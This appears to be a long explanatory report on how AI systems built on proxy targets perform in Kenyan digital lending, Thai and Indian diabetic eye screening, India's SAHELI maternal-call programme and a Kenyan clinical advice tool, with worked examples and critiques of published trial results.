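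The Central Bank of Kenya gained the power to license and supervise digital lenders in December 2021, and the Data Protection Act of 2019 covers how they use personal data. By mid-2025, licensed lenders had lent about $594 million and had roughly 5.5 million active accounts, according to Finance in Africa. The central bank was still reworking its rules for lenders that don't take deposits when Mwesigwa and colleagues did their fieldwork in 2025. Their 2026 paper describes the law on credit information as unclear about alternative data, and much of the startups' data collection as borderline legal or illegal. The rules they describe don't require lenders to check whether their loans leave people better off.

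### When borrowers learn what raises a score

Borrowers who want higher limits learn what raises them. A data scientist at a Kenyan bank said customers had realised that using their accounts more often increased their limits, so the bank capped how far a limit could rise in this way. Two friends who send the same 1,000 shillings back and forth use their accounts more but are no more likely to repay. Defences against this kind of adversarial Goodhart can also hurt honest applicants. One startup treats repeated applications from a single phone as suspicious, although many poorer Kenyans share phones.

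Companies usually respond to gaming by keeping the formula secret and retraining the model. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) presents an alternative, a model that accounts for expected gaming from the start.

To illustrate the method with a single behaviour, suppose a formula adds β shillings to someone's limit for each phone call, and the person values each shilling of extra limit at one shilling. Making d more calls than usual costs the person cd²/2 shillings, so each extra call is harder than the last. The person's net gain, βd − cd²/2, is highest when d = β/c. If β is 3 and c is 0.5, the person makes six extra calls. If c is 30, even one extra call isn't worthwhile.

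Let x be the number of calls someone would normally make and y the quantity the lender wants to predict. An ordinary regression chooses α and β to minimise the average of

(y − α − βx)².

The manipulation-resistant version minimises the average of

(y − α − β(x + β/c))²,

which fits the formula to how people will behave once they know it. If everyone exaggerated by the same amount, the lender could cancel it out by lowering α. The real trouble is that c varies from person to person, so the formula rewards whoever finds it easiest to fake. With several behaviours, the method moves weight towards those that are harder to fake.

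To estimate these costs, the researchers ran an experiment with smartphone owners in Nairobi. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, reports 1,557 participants. An app recorded how they used their phones. In some weeks they got a flat payment, and in others they earned money for a particular behaviour, such as 3 shillings for each evening text. The difference between the weeks showed how easily people could change each behaviour. The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) puts the cost parameter c about 14 times higher for outgoing calls than for outgoing texts.

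In the last phase, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified them as, for example, high earners. The team randomly varied whether the app used a standard or a manipulation-resistant model, and whether participants saw the formula. Those who saw it also got sliders to try out different behaviours. Disclosure worsened the performance of the standard models by 23% and of the manipulation-resistant ones by 9.3%. A lender or agency that fears gaming could use this approach to estimate how much disclosure would worsen its model's performance before publishing the formula.

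The evidence for credit scoring is indirect, because the models predicted traits such as income and intelligence, and participants earned a reward they did not have to repay. Few lenders would want to run months of experiments. The appendix tests a cheaper option, asking people how much they would change their behaviour. For the income model, the predicted typical error after disclosure is $3.88 with the standard method, $3.64 with the method using survey answers and $3.59 with the method using experimental data. For intelligence, the three errors are almost the same.

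If a credit score is built to predict repayment, the lender will keep approving the taxi driver and refusing the mother even after the score is made resistant to manipulation.

### Putting welfare into the score

Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data*, propose a rule that counts both sides. For each applicant, let p be the lender's expected profit and w the expected change in the applicant's welfare. The lender approves the loan if

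(1 − α)p + αw ≥ 0,

where α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on welfare (it has nothing to do with the α in the regression above). The table applies this rule to the three invented applicants.

| Weight on welfare (α) | Who gets a loan | Lender's expected profit | Total change in welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Seamstress and driver | 70 cents | +$1 |
| 0.1 | All three | 47.5 cents | +$7 |
| 0.2 | Seamstress and mother | 12.5 cents | +$10 |

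Moving from the first row to the second costs the lender 22.5 cents and adds $6 of welfare. The next step costs 35 cents and adds only $3. Rolf and colleagues prove that returns diminish in this way in general. They also prove that when p and w are estimated, the rule is still the best of those that use only the estimates, provided the estimates are right on average. They tested the rule on fisheries and on recommendations for about 40,000 YouTube videos, but not on loans.

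The Nigerian researchers planned a score of this kind, and *Credit Scores That Prioritize Customer Welfare* (2023) builds one from their trial data. Predicted gains in well-being were largest among people with the lowest credit scores, whereas Innovations for Poverty Action, in its description of the project, expected people who benefit from a loan to be more likely to repay it. The paper estimates that the lender could raise average welfare by 11% by giving up 0.1% of its profit, where profit means money repaid minus money lent.

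That percentage gain is hard to interpret because average predicted welfare under pure profit maximisation was below zero. The estimates for people with high scores are also uncertain, because the lender approved them in both arms of the trial, leaving almost no one to compare them with. This version of the model uses only the credit score, so it predicts the same welfare for any two applicants with the same score and could not tell the seamstress from the driver. It can only change which ranges of scores the lender approves.

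No lender appears to use a welfare-sensitive score yet. The 2023 paper suggests that regulators could ask lenders to disclose welfare measures, which may be more realistic than waiting for lenders to give up profit voluntarily. Collecting the data need not be very hard. According to Chen and colleagues, consumer lenders commonly approve some rejected applicants at random to test their models. A lender that does this could interview those borrowers a year later, along with a similar group it refused, and find out who had gained.

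## Eye disease screening in Thai clinics

Google trained a model to grade photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease as specialists do. A patient with a severe grade usually needs treatment, so the grade is a much closer proxy for need than loan repayment, which is only loosely connected to a borrower's welfare. The difficulties in Thailand came mostly from photographs that the model did not grade, and from the journeys patients had to make as a result.

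### Too few specialists

In diabetic retinopathy, high blood sugar damages the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The vessels leak, and in the advanced stage fragile new ones grow. Patients may notice nothing early on. Brant, Singh and colleagues report in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (2025) that half of untreated eyes with severe advanced disease go blind within five years, and laser treatment and injections significantly reduce the risk.

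Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). That is one specialist for every 22,500 patients. Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019) report in *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* that half of the country's 1,500 ophthalmologists work in Bangkok, while most patients live 100 km or more from a provincial hospital. Specialists can't examine everyone, so someone has to decide which patients should travel to see one.

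Thailand's free national screening programme began in 2013. Staff photograph each eye and trained graders read the pictures, as Limwattanayingyong, Nganthavee and colleagues (2020) describe in *Longitudinal Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in a Nationwide Screening Program*. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, found that most nurses felt able to spot retinopathy but not to judge its severity. Nurses emailed normal-looking photographs to an ophthalmologist in batches covering several weeks, then typically waited another week or two for the results. Google's model could in principle give a result within ten minutes, while the patient was still in the clinic.

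### Matching a specialist and saving sight

Google developed the model, a neural network, on more than 130,000 retinal photographs that eye doctors had graded on a scale from no retinopathy to the most advanced stage. Training adjusted the network until its grades agreed with the doctors'. Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues then tested it on 25,326 photographs from Thailand's screening programme, all of them clear enough to grade. It caught 97% of cases of moderate or worse disease and correctly cleared 96% of the rest.

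A correct grade saves nobody's sight unless several other things go right. The camera has to produce a usable photograph, and the patient has to reach a specialist who has time to see them and can treat them. An accuracy test covers only the prediction, one of the five links between a need and a result. (Clinicians' error ratings, a yardstick for a language model in Kenya, have the same limit.)

Thailand's health ministry aims to screen 60% of people with diabetes for eye disease each year. Ruamviboonsuk, Thongthong and colleagues (2023) point out in *Implementation of an Integrated System of Artificial Intelligence and Referral Tracking* that the share of people screened doesn't show how many go on to see a retinal specialist.

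### Eight months in eleven clinics

Beede and colleagues regularly visited eleven clinics in Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai provinces over eight months. They watched nurses carry out eye screenings and interviewed them about the work, while a separate study measured the system's accuracy on patients who agreed to take part.

The system graded only photographs that met a set quality standard, and it rejected more than a fifth of the photographs. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor lighting, and blurs or dark patches can hide the parts of the eye that a grader needs to see. The system also had to upload each photograph, and several clinics had slow internet connections. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten people in the first two hours.

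Nurses told patients with rejected photographs to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. This was hard on people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses were especially frustrated when they thought a rejected photograph showed a healthy eye. They sometimes lost time retaking or editing pictures so that the system would accept them.

During the study, the team changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed rejected photographs alongside the patient's medical records before anyone had to travel (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). This spared some patients a needless journey, missed work and worry about a possible false alarm.

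Several nurses said that doctors dismissed their readings, and they hoped the system's results would back them up. Beede told MIT Technology Review that one nurse, who had screened 1,000 patients on her own, was "unstoppable" with the system.

The fieldwork is good evidence of how rejections burdened patients. It can't show how many patients stayed at home or lost sight as a result, because the researchers studied how the clinics worked and did not track patients' eye health over time.

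### What a strict quality gate does to the numbers

Poor photographs are harder to grade correctly, so a system that refuses them will be more accurate on the rest. Researchers often leave these refusals out of the accuracy figure. Rahmati, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*, note that about 31 studies in poorer countries left ungradable images out of their reported results.

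Suppose 1,000 people are screened, and 100 of them have sight-threatening disease. A strict quality gate rejects 200 photographs and a looser one rejects 50. Disease is equally common among patients with good and bad photographs. The model correctly classifies 95% of the 800 patients whose photographs pass the strict gate, and 80% of the 150 whose photographs pass only the looser one. Both rates are the same for people with and without the disease.

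Clinics refer patients to a specialist if their photograph shows disease or if the image-quality gate rejects it. Of the patients told they may have the disease, 75% go. Only 40% of those with a rejected photograph go, since nobody has told them that anything is wrong.

| Of 1,000 people who come | Strict gate | Looser gate |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs graded | 800 | 950 |
| Correct results among graded photographs | 95% | 93% |
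| Correct results among everyone who came | 76% | 88% |
| People with the disease whom the model detects | 76 | 88 |
| People referred to a specialist | 312 | 201 |
| People with the disease who reach a specialist | 65 | 68 |
| People without the disease who make the trip | 99 | 65 |

The strict gate scores better on the usual accuracy measure, but it gives 150 fewer people a same-day result, sends 34 more healthy people on a journey, and gets three fewer people with the disease to a specialist.

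The last comparison depends on who travels. Among people with the disease and a doubtful photograph, let s be the share the model would detect, b the share of detected patients who go to a specialist, and a the share of rejected patients who go. Grading the photograph gets more of them to a specialist if

s × b > a.

In the example, s × b is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, so the strict gate would do better only if more than 60% of rejected patients made the trip. A clinic where a specialist can see people the same afternoon might reach that figure, which would make the strict gate safer there, but it would be a poor choice for a clinic 100 km from the nearest hospital. A health service can't use accuracy on graded photographs to decide where to set the gate, because that accuracy contains no information about a or b.

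### Accuracy and scale after the field study

The 2020 findings came from an early trial, and later accuracy results were good. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports on 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. Regional retina specialists checked every photograph as a safeguard, and a separate panel of specialists set the reference grades. The system caught 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the regional specialists, and both correctly cleared about 95% of the other patients. This is a strong result because few places in Thailand have a retina specialist on hand.

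The sites referred 31.5% of patients, including people with ungradable photographs or poor vision. If Thailand met its 60% screening goal and referred the same share of patients, it would make about 850,000 referrals a year, or more than 4,000 for each retinal specialist. General ophthalmologists could see some of these patients, but these figures support the warning by Yuan and Lee (2022), in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, that specialist care might not be available after a referral. They called the hoped-for benefits, including better attendance, "implied but unproven".

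India has used the system on a much larger scale, screening more than 600,000 people in the state of Tamil Nadu by 2025. Brant and colleagues compared the system's results on a random sample of 4,537 photographs taken between 2019 and 2023 with the grades of American ophthalmologists. Among gradable photographs, the system detected 97.0% of severe or advanced cases and cleared 96.4% of the rest.

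The system still rejected 20.9% of the photographs as ungradable, about the same share as in the Thai clinics, while the ophthalmologists rejected only 13.1%. For people over 60, the system rejected 32.5%, possibly because of cataracts and pupils that don't open fully. Brant and colleagues explain that the developers had set the image-quality check to favour accurate grading, and that each institution could in principle choose its own setting.

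They also report that the system missed none of the 146 severe or advanced cases, meaning that it referred them all. The published percentages imply that it declined to grade the photographs in about 13 of these cases, which counted as referred because a rejection leads to a referral. This is a reasonable description of the system's advice, but whether the advice protected those patients depends on whether they followed the referral.

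### Who reached a specialist

Some later studies counted completed referrals. In *Transforming Non-Digital, Clinical Workflows to Detect and Track Vision-Threatening Diabetic Retinopathy*, Chotcomwongse, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2025) followed patients from a Thai community hospital where the AI system and trained staff alternated weeks grading photographs. The system referred 201 of 645 patients. A retinal specialist who reviewed the photographs agreed with 129 of these referrals, and 115 of those 129 patients (89%) went to the referral centre.

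In the other weeks, staff flagged 175 of 730 patients. They sent only 11 straight to the referral centre, and eight of those (73%) went. The other 164 got an appointment with a visiting general ophthalmologist, and 116 of them turned up.

The gap between 89% and 73% is weak evidence, because one person more or less among the 11 would move the second figure by nine points. The difference between 115 people and eight is more striking, but the system also referred people whose photographs could not be graded, so some of the 115 may not have had the disease. Patients in the AI group also got text-message reminders. Partway through, staff began using drops to widen patients' pupils, which makes photographs clearer.

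Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues (2026), in *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways*, combined this study with five others, from the United States, China and Rwanda. Patients were 1.89 times as likely to complete a referral after AI-assisted screening (95% interval 1.18 to 3.03). Leigh and colleagues rate this evidence as low-certainty because the results varied widely and studies with less favourable results may have gone unpublished. Most of the programmes had also added reminders, phone calls or patient education, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the AI.

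The Rwandan study, a randomised trial, isolated the effect of giving people their results faster. An AI system selected 275 people who needed a referral. Of those told immediately, 51.5% attended the referral, compared with 39.6% of those told three to five days later, after a human had graded the photographs. The trial excluded people with ungradable photographs, so it provides no evidence about the patients the Thai clinics had the most trouble with.

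In October 2026 the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine announced, in *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care*, that people who had AI-supported screening were almost twice as likely to attend a specialist appointment. Beijing Daily (2026) identifies the study as a randomised trial and links it to Tanzania. Together with the Rwandan trial, this is fairly good evidence that AI screening leads more people to see a specialist, probably in large part because they get their results sooner.

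Retinal photographs can also help without AI. *Effectiveness of Teleretinal Imaging–Based Hospital Referral Compared With Universal Referral* (Joseph, Kim and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial of 801 patients in India. More people attended the eye hospital when their own doctor's office took retinal photographs than when it simply referred everyone with diabetes.

*AI-Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care* (Atta, 2026) reports that AI screening cut the cost per diagnosed case by about 52% compared with physician referral for screening. Most of the saving came from lower indirect costs to patients and their carers. In that deployment, 93.6% of screenings succeeded, which meant far fewer people had to return because of a bad photograph.

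### Treatment and sight

None of the Thai and Indian evaluations of Google's system reports how many patients received treatment or kept their sight. In 2022, Google registered a trial of the system's impact in the Delhi region, but MedPath's *A study to evaluate the impact of a software* still listed it as not yet recruiting in 2025. The abstract of *Effectiveness of artificial intelligence screening in preventing vision loss from diabetes* states that the effect of AI screening on vision loss "is not known". In its simulation, 1,535 of every 100,000 people lose vision over five years with AI screening, compared with 1,625 with examinations by an eye-care provider.

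Screening's effect on sight is slow to measure, but health services have measured it for programmes in which people read the photographs. *Teleophthalmology and retina* credits a programme that began in Stockholm in 1990 with a 45% fall in new cases of blindness. England started national screening in 2003, and by 2009–10 diabetic retinopathy was no longer the leading cause of certified blindness among working-age adults, according to Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*. Diabetes treatment improved over the same years, so screening may not explain all of the improvement. Still, both countries recorded who went blind, and such records would allow a health service to check whether its screening was working.

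Thailand plans to expand AI retinal screening. In November 2026 the health ministry and the drug company Bayer announced a plan to screen 4 million people, in a press release on the Thai news site Sanook (2026). If the system rejects photographs at the rate Brant and colleagues found in India, more than 800,000 of those people will leave without a result.

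## Choosing which mothers to call in an Indian health programme

ARMMAN, an Indian nonprofit that works on maternal and child health, sends recorded advice by phone to pregnant women and new mothers. Its mMitra programme began in the slums of Mumbai. *The Elusive Path Toward Measuring Health Outcomes* describes the programme's 145 messages, in Hindi or Marathi, which run from the sixth week of pregnancy to the child's first birthday. About 90% of the women live below the World Bank's international poverty line. Roughly 22% drop out within three months, and many others listen less over time.

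Health workers can win back some mothers with a live call, in which they explain the programme, move the messages to a better hour or correct a delivery date. But they could make only about 1,000 calls a week, while about 20,000 women were joining each month, according to *Expanding impact of mobile health programs* (Verma, Singh and colleagues, 2023). From April 2022, SAHELI, an AI system that ARMMAN developed with researchers at Google, chose which mothers to call. It had reached more than 350,000 mothers by the time the project ended in summer 2025, according to *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026).

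ARMMAN wants healthier mothers and babies. SAHELI's objective is to keep as many women as possible listening.

### A restless bandit

The researchers first tried to predict which women would drop out. That produced a list too long for the staff to work through, and a call wouldn't necessarily help a woman who was likely to drop out. They switched to a restless bandit model. A bandit problem is choosing which of several slot machines to play, and it is "restless" if the machines keep changing even when nobody plays them. In SAHELI, each woman corresponds to a machine and a live call to a play, and her listening can change from week to week whether or not anyone calls.

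Each week a woman is in one of two states. She is engaged (s = 1) if she listens to at least one automated message for more than 30 seconds, and not engaged (s = 0) otherwise. Her chance of being engaged next week depends on her present state and on whether she gets a call, so the model needs four probabilities for each woman. The reward is

R(s) = s,

or one point for each woman in each engaged week. The planner tries to maximise the total over all women and future weeks, with later weeks discounted, while making no more than a fixed number of calls a week.

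The average message lasts a minute, so a woman who hears half of one message earns the same point as a woman who hears every message to the end, regardless of either woman's health.

With thousands of women, computing the best plan exactly is impractical. The usual shortcut, which Peter Whittle proposed in 1988, is to score each woman separately. The planner receives an imaginary bonus for every week in which nobody calls her, and her score, called the Whittle index, is the smallest bonus that would make not calling her as good as calling her. The more a call would achieve, the bigger the bonus has to be, so staff phone the women with the highest indices.

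The four probabilities have to come from past data, but few women had ever received a live call. The team therefore grouped earlier participants by how their listening had changed without calls, and pooled each group's records to estimate the effect of a call. SAHELI assigned a new woman to one of 20 groups using her age, education, income and other registration details. The resulting predictions were rough. On a scale from 0 to 1, the predicted probabilities without a call differed from the observed ones by 0.40 on average, although the observed ones were also noisy because they came from a few weeks of each woman's listening.

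### Two women and one call

In an invented example, two women have stopped listening and a health worker has time to phone one of them. Let p be the chance that a woman resumes next week without a call, a the chance that she resumes after a call, and r the chance that a woman who is already listening carries on without one. If later weeks count in full and calls make no difference to women who already listen, the Whittle index of a woman who has stopped is

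(a − p) / (1 − (r − p)).

The numerator is the extra chance that the mother listens next week. That advantage is multiplied by r − p each week afterwards, so dividing by 1 − (r − p) gives the total over all weeks.

| | Sunita | Meena |
|---|---|---|
| Circumstances | Healthy, has her own phone, sister is a nurse | Severe anaemia, shares her husband's phone |
| Resumes without a call (p) | 0.2 | 0.1 |
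| Resumes after a call (a) | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Keeps listening once engaged (r) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Extra engaged weeks from a call | 1.0 | 0.4 |

The system picks Sunita. Calling Meena would be better if a week of messages improved her health more than 2.5 times as much as it improved Sunita's, but the reward doesn't account for how much each woman's health improves. More accurate probabilities wouldn't help. SAHELI already ranks people by gain instead of need, as some economists propose for cash aid, but it measures the gain in weeks of listening.

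### Trials of the effect on listening

Mate, Madaan and colleagues (2021), in *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, randomly divided 23,003 women into three groups. For seven weeks, staff phoned about 225 women a week from each of two groups, choosing them by Whittle index in one and by order of enrolment in the other. They made no such calls to the third group, although any woman could still request one.

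A second trial, described in a 2026 review by Verma and colleagues, tested training the model with decision-focused learning. Ordinary training makes the predicted probabilities as accurate as possible, whereas decision-focused learning adjusts them so that the calls chosen would have led to the most listening in past records. The trial split 9,000 women equally among the two methods and a group that received no calls from staff. Staff made 300 calls a week under each method for six weeks.

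The studies count "engagement drops". If 100 fewer women are listening than at the start, and this lasts three weeks, that is 300 drops.

| Study | Drops without staff calls | How staff chose whom to call | Drops prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, 7 weeks | 1,944 | Order of enrolment | 101 (5%) |
| | | Whittle index | 622 (32%) |
| Second trial, 6 weeks | 1,765 | Whittle index, ordinary training | 181 (10%) |
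| | | Whittle index, decision-focused | 560 (31%) |
| SAHELI in use, 12 weeks | 1,075 | Whittle index | 328 (31%) |

In the first trial, each call chosen by the index added about 0.4 engaged weeks, compared with 0.06 for calls made in order of enrolment. The index's improvement over no calls was statistically significant (p = 0.044), but its improvement over calling in order of enrolment was less certain (p = 0.098).

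A small number of calls produced real gains, but they were modest for the programme as a whole. Google Research's *Using ML to Boost Engagement with a Maternal and Child Health Program* describes the first result as a 30% increase in listenership, which is easy to misread. The group without calls had about 23,700 engaged weeks in total, so an extra 622 is an increase of about 2.6%. In the check on SAHELI in use, which compared 5,000 women with a group of the same size, women listened for an average of 12 seconds more over three months. That average includes women who got no call, and the quarter who had listened least beforehand gained 39 seconds.

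### From listening to health

Some evidence supports the messages. *Effects of an mHealth voice message service (mMitra) on maternal health knowledge* (Murthy, Chandrasekharan and colleagues, 2020) and *The Impact of an mHealth Voice Message Service (mMitra) on Infant Care* (Murthy, Chandrasekharan and colleagues, 2019) evaluated them in pseudo-randomised trials, where assignment to groups is not strictly random. SAHELI's developers cite this work as evidence that regular listening improves knowledge and care, but it doesn't follow that the extra listening from a live call does the same.

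*Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions* (2024) acknowledges that the developers had until then judged SAHELI only by how much women listened to the programme's messages. Its survey of women's health knowledge and behaviour was inconclusive. Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues then ran a larger trial with 34,453 women, reported in *Beyond Listenership* (2025). They randomly assigned half the women to be eligible for live calls. The system selected women from both halves, but staff phoned only those selected from the eligible half. The women selected from the other half served as the comparison.

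Listening rose by 3.6% among the women who got calls and fell by 8.5% in the comparison group. Months later, interviewers who did not know which group each woman was in surveyed 701 women who had received a call and 850 who had not. The table gives some of the answers from the first two of the trial's three cohorts.

| Answer | No call | Call | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still takes iron after the birth | 23.4% | 28.3% | 0.098 |
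| Still takes calcium after the birth | 24.4% | 30.6% | 0.041 |
| Reports a birth weight of 2.5 or more | 76.6% | 83.6% | 0.008 |
| Took the recommended iron in pregnancy | 83.6% | 82.7% | 0.777 |
| Took the recommended calcium in pregnancy | 83.6% | 83.4% | 0.993 |
| Says a baby should feed at night | 98.2% | 96.2% | 0.103 |

Dasgupta and colleagues present the first three rows as statistically significant improvements. The iron result misses the usual 0.05 threshold, and it is hardly stronger than the result for night feeding, where the women who got no call did better. They report results for 22 questions, so about one would fall below 0.05 by chance even if calls had no effect. A standard correction for 22 tests would require a p-value below about 0.0023, and none of the results meets that threshold. The team found no significant difference in the third cohort, and they suggest that these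 women were already listening more, so a little more listening had no further effect.

Dasgupta and colleagues read the birth-weight result as a sign that mothers knew more, but 99% of women in both groups said they knew their baby's weight. Answers get credit if they are 2.5 or more, presumably in kilograms, which is the usual cut-off for low birth weight. Taken literally, then, the result means that the calls led to heavier babies. That would be surprising from a single phone call, and chance or differences between the surveyed groups seem more likely explanations.

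The groups could well have differed, because the survey included women from the first half only if they had answered the health worker's call, as 77% did, and this condition did not apply to the comparison women. The team matched women on their Whittle index, which may not capture how likely they are to answer the phone. Both groups did have to answer the survey call, which probably removes some of this difference.

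The calcium result is encouraging, but Verma and colleagues' 2026 review overstates it by concluding that the trial confirmed a direct link from engagement to better health behaviour. The trial compared calls with no calls, so it also can't show whether calling the women SAHELI chose improved health more than calling women by rota or calling those at greatest risk would have.

### Why listening is a reasonable target, and where it falls short

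A woman can't act on advice she hasn't heard. The phone system logs listening for every woman every week, so SAHELI can respond within days. Deaths and serious complications are rare, and most come months after the decision about whom to call, so a system that waited for health outcomes would have almost nothing to learn from during a pregnancy. The survey of behaviour also reached fewer than 5% of the women in the trial.

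The calls also went disproportionately to poorer women, as ARMMAN wanted. Verma, Singh and colleagues report that women with little or no schooling made up 2.8% of those enrolled but 5.5% of those SAHELI selected. Households earning 5,000 to 10,000 rupees a month accounted for about 30% of enrolments and almost 40% of calls.

However, the reward doesn't guarantee this. For *IRL for Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications in Maternal and Child Health* (2024), Jain, Varakantham and colleagues interviewed ARMMAN staff and learned that the algorithm gave similar priority to mothers at very different levels of risk. Their data came from 2021, before SAHELI's full deployment. Staff thought a call did less for low-risk women, who had other sources of help. ARMMAN's risk score gives one point each for low education, low income and not owning a phone. This score is also a proxy, although ARMMAN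 had found that it correlates strongly with later health outcomes.

SAHELI also skipped women who had not listened to any message for six weeks. Many of their phone numbers were probably wrong or out of service, but the rule would also exclude a woman whose husband had started taking the phone to work. The person listening may not be the mother. Researchers asked 134 people who remembered a live call whether it had led to more regular listening, and four were husbands who said they had not asked their wives.

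Staff judgement and a risk score provide some evidence that listening diverged from need, but no study has shown that women's health suffered because SAHELI called someone else. A proxy failure here is therefore plausible but unproven.

### Changing the reward

Jain and colleagues simulated a fix that gave more points when high-risk women listened, but it left 388 of the 597 high-risk women with no chance of getting a call. The simulation used data on 2,127 women and allowed 71 calls a week. High-risk women earned one point for an engaged week and none otherwise, while low-risk women earned 0.3 points in either state so that calling them would gain nothing. The system was still maximising listening among high-risk women, so it kept choosing those who responded best.

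The alternative method learns the reward from staff instructions. A manager looks at who received calls over the past ten weeks and gives a directive, such as moving calls from women with risk scores of 0 and 1 to women with scores of 2 and 3. A program rewrites the past call records to fit the directive, then searches for rewards that would make the rewritten choices likely. The manager sees a simulation of the consequences before deciding whether to use the new rewards. With this method, only seven high-risk women had no chance of a call.

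Shifting calls towards a group did not always increase its listening much. When the directive favoured less educated women who did not own their phones, calls to women without their own phone rose by 54%, but their listening rose by only 1%. Whether the shift is worthwhile depends on how much more each message helps these women than others, which nobody has measured.

*A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks* (Behari, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that lets staff state their priorities in plain English. Google's Gemini Pro language model turns each instruction into several candidate rewards, written as code. The system simulates each candidate, and the language model uses a summary of which groups benefited to pick the best one, then writes new candidates based on it. The method averaged 0.93 over 16 instructions, on a scale where random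 calls score 0 and a reward written by people for that exact goal scores 1. The standard reward, which treats all women alike, averaged 0.57.

The language model made mistakes when instructions were vague. One instruction was to prioritise "technically challenged" women, by which the researchers meant women who relied on a husband's or relative's phone. In one attempt, the model rewarded listening by women who were illiterate, used a husband's phone or had chosen evening calls. In another, it added a condition about which organisation had enrolled the women. A manager would have to check the simulated results to notice such mistakes.

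A clear instruction can also have side effects. Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Act*, found that asking the language model to prioritise low-income women reduced the benefit to highly educated women, which a manager might not have intended. Telling the model to avoid such shifts barely helped. In their remedy, the language model still proposes rewards, but a separate program scores each candidate reward on every aim and makes the final choice. The manager decides how to combine the scores, for example by adding them up or by judging each candidate on its worst score. This increased the benefit to the favoured groups and cut unintended shifts to about a third of their previous size. The data came from ARMMAN, but the researchers had to invent the effects of calls because too few women had received one.

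All three methods were tested only in simulation. They still reward listening, but give it different weights for different women. Those weights could have put Meena ahead of Sunita if someone at ARMMAN had asked for them and the records had shown Meena's risk.

### Fairness between groups

A planner can also try to make results more equal between groups. *Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2023) reports simulations in which fairer policies made outcomes two to four times more equal and reduced the total reward by at most 15%. One policy that put the worst-off group above all else was wasteful because it used calls on groups that gained little from them. A second method, which balanced gains across groups, avoided much of this waste. Verma, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Group Fairness in Predict-Then-Optimize Settings for Restless Bandits*, built fairness into the training of the prediction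 model as well, and also found large gains in equality with little loss of total reward.

For mMitra, though, equal listening would not mean equal benefit if some women need the advice more. The 2023 simulations also covered a diabetes programme, where the reward could be the patient's blood sugar. ARMMAN's records contain registration details and listening times, but no weekly health measure that could serve as the reward.

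## A language model advising clinicians in Kenya

Penda Health runs 16 low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has completed three years of training and a one-year internship and often has no doctor to consult. Since 2024 these clinicians have had AI Consult, a tool that sends their notes to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o and shows them the model's advice. Penda built the tool with its medical-records supplier, and OpenAI contributed computing credits and technical guidance.

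Penda wants the tool to make patients better off. Doctors who graded the clinicians' notes found fewer errors when clinicians had the tool, but a randomised trial published in 2026 found no clear effect on how patients fared.

### Green, yellow and red

The current version runs in the background. When a clinician finishes one part of the record, such as the patient's complaint, the tests or the diagnosis, and moves to the next, the software sends the model the notes so far, without the patient's name, and instructions that include a summary of Kenyan treatment guidelines. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action in under three seconds on average.

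Green appears as a tick and requires no action. Yellow signals a moderate concern and appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore. Red signals a possible danger to the patient and opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The clinician can then leave the decision as it was or change it, in which case the model checks it again.

Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. Vyonne Njeri, the clinician, thought he had a cold until a yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate. She listened to his chest, heard a whoosh and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

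### What doctors found in the notes

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied the tool's introduction in 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave the tool to about half the clinicians in each clinic, so 57 had it and 49 worked without it. The study reports 39,849 visits, although the visits in its two groups add up to 39,579. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

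A panel of 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, read the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They scored the history-taking, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The table covers the main period, from March onwards, and its error rates are derived from the reductions that Korom and colleagues report.

| Type of error | Visits with an error, no tool | Visits with an error, tool | Relative reduction |
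|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 27.8% | 19.0% | 32% |
| Tests | 34.9% | 31.3% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 34.5% | 29.0% | 16% |
| Treatment | 56.6% | 49.4% | 13% |

If the ratings are right, the tool prevented a treatment error in about one visit in 14. But when two doctors rated the same visit, they agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error.

Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit, and about 39% answered. Of those who answered, 3.8% in the tool group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). The two groups were also about equally likely to have gone to another clinic or a pharmacy.

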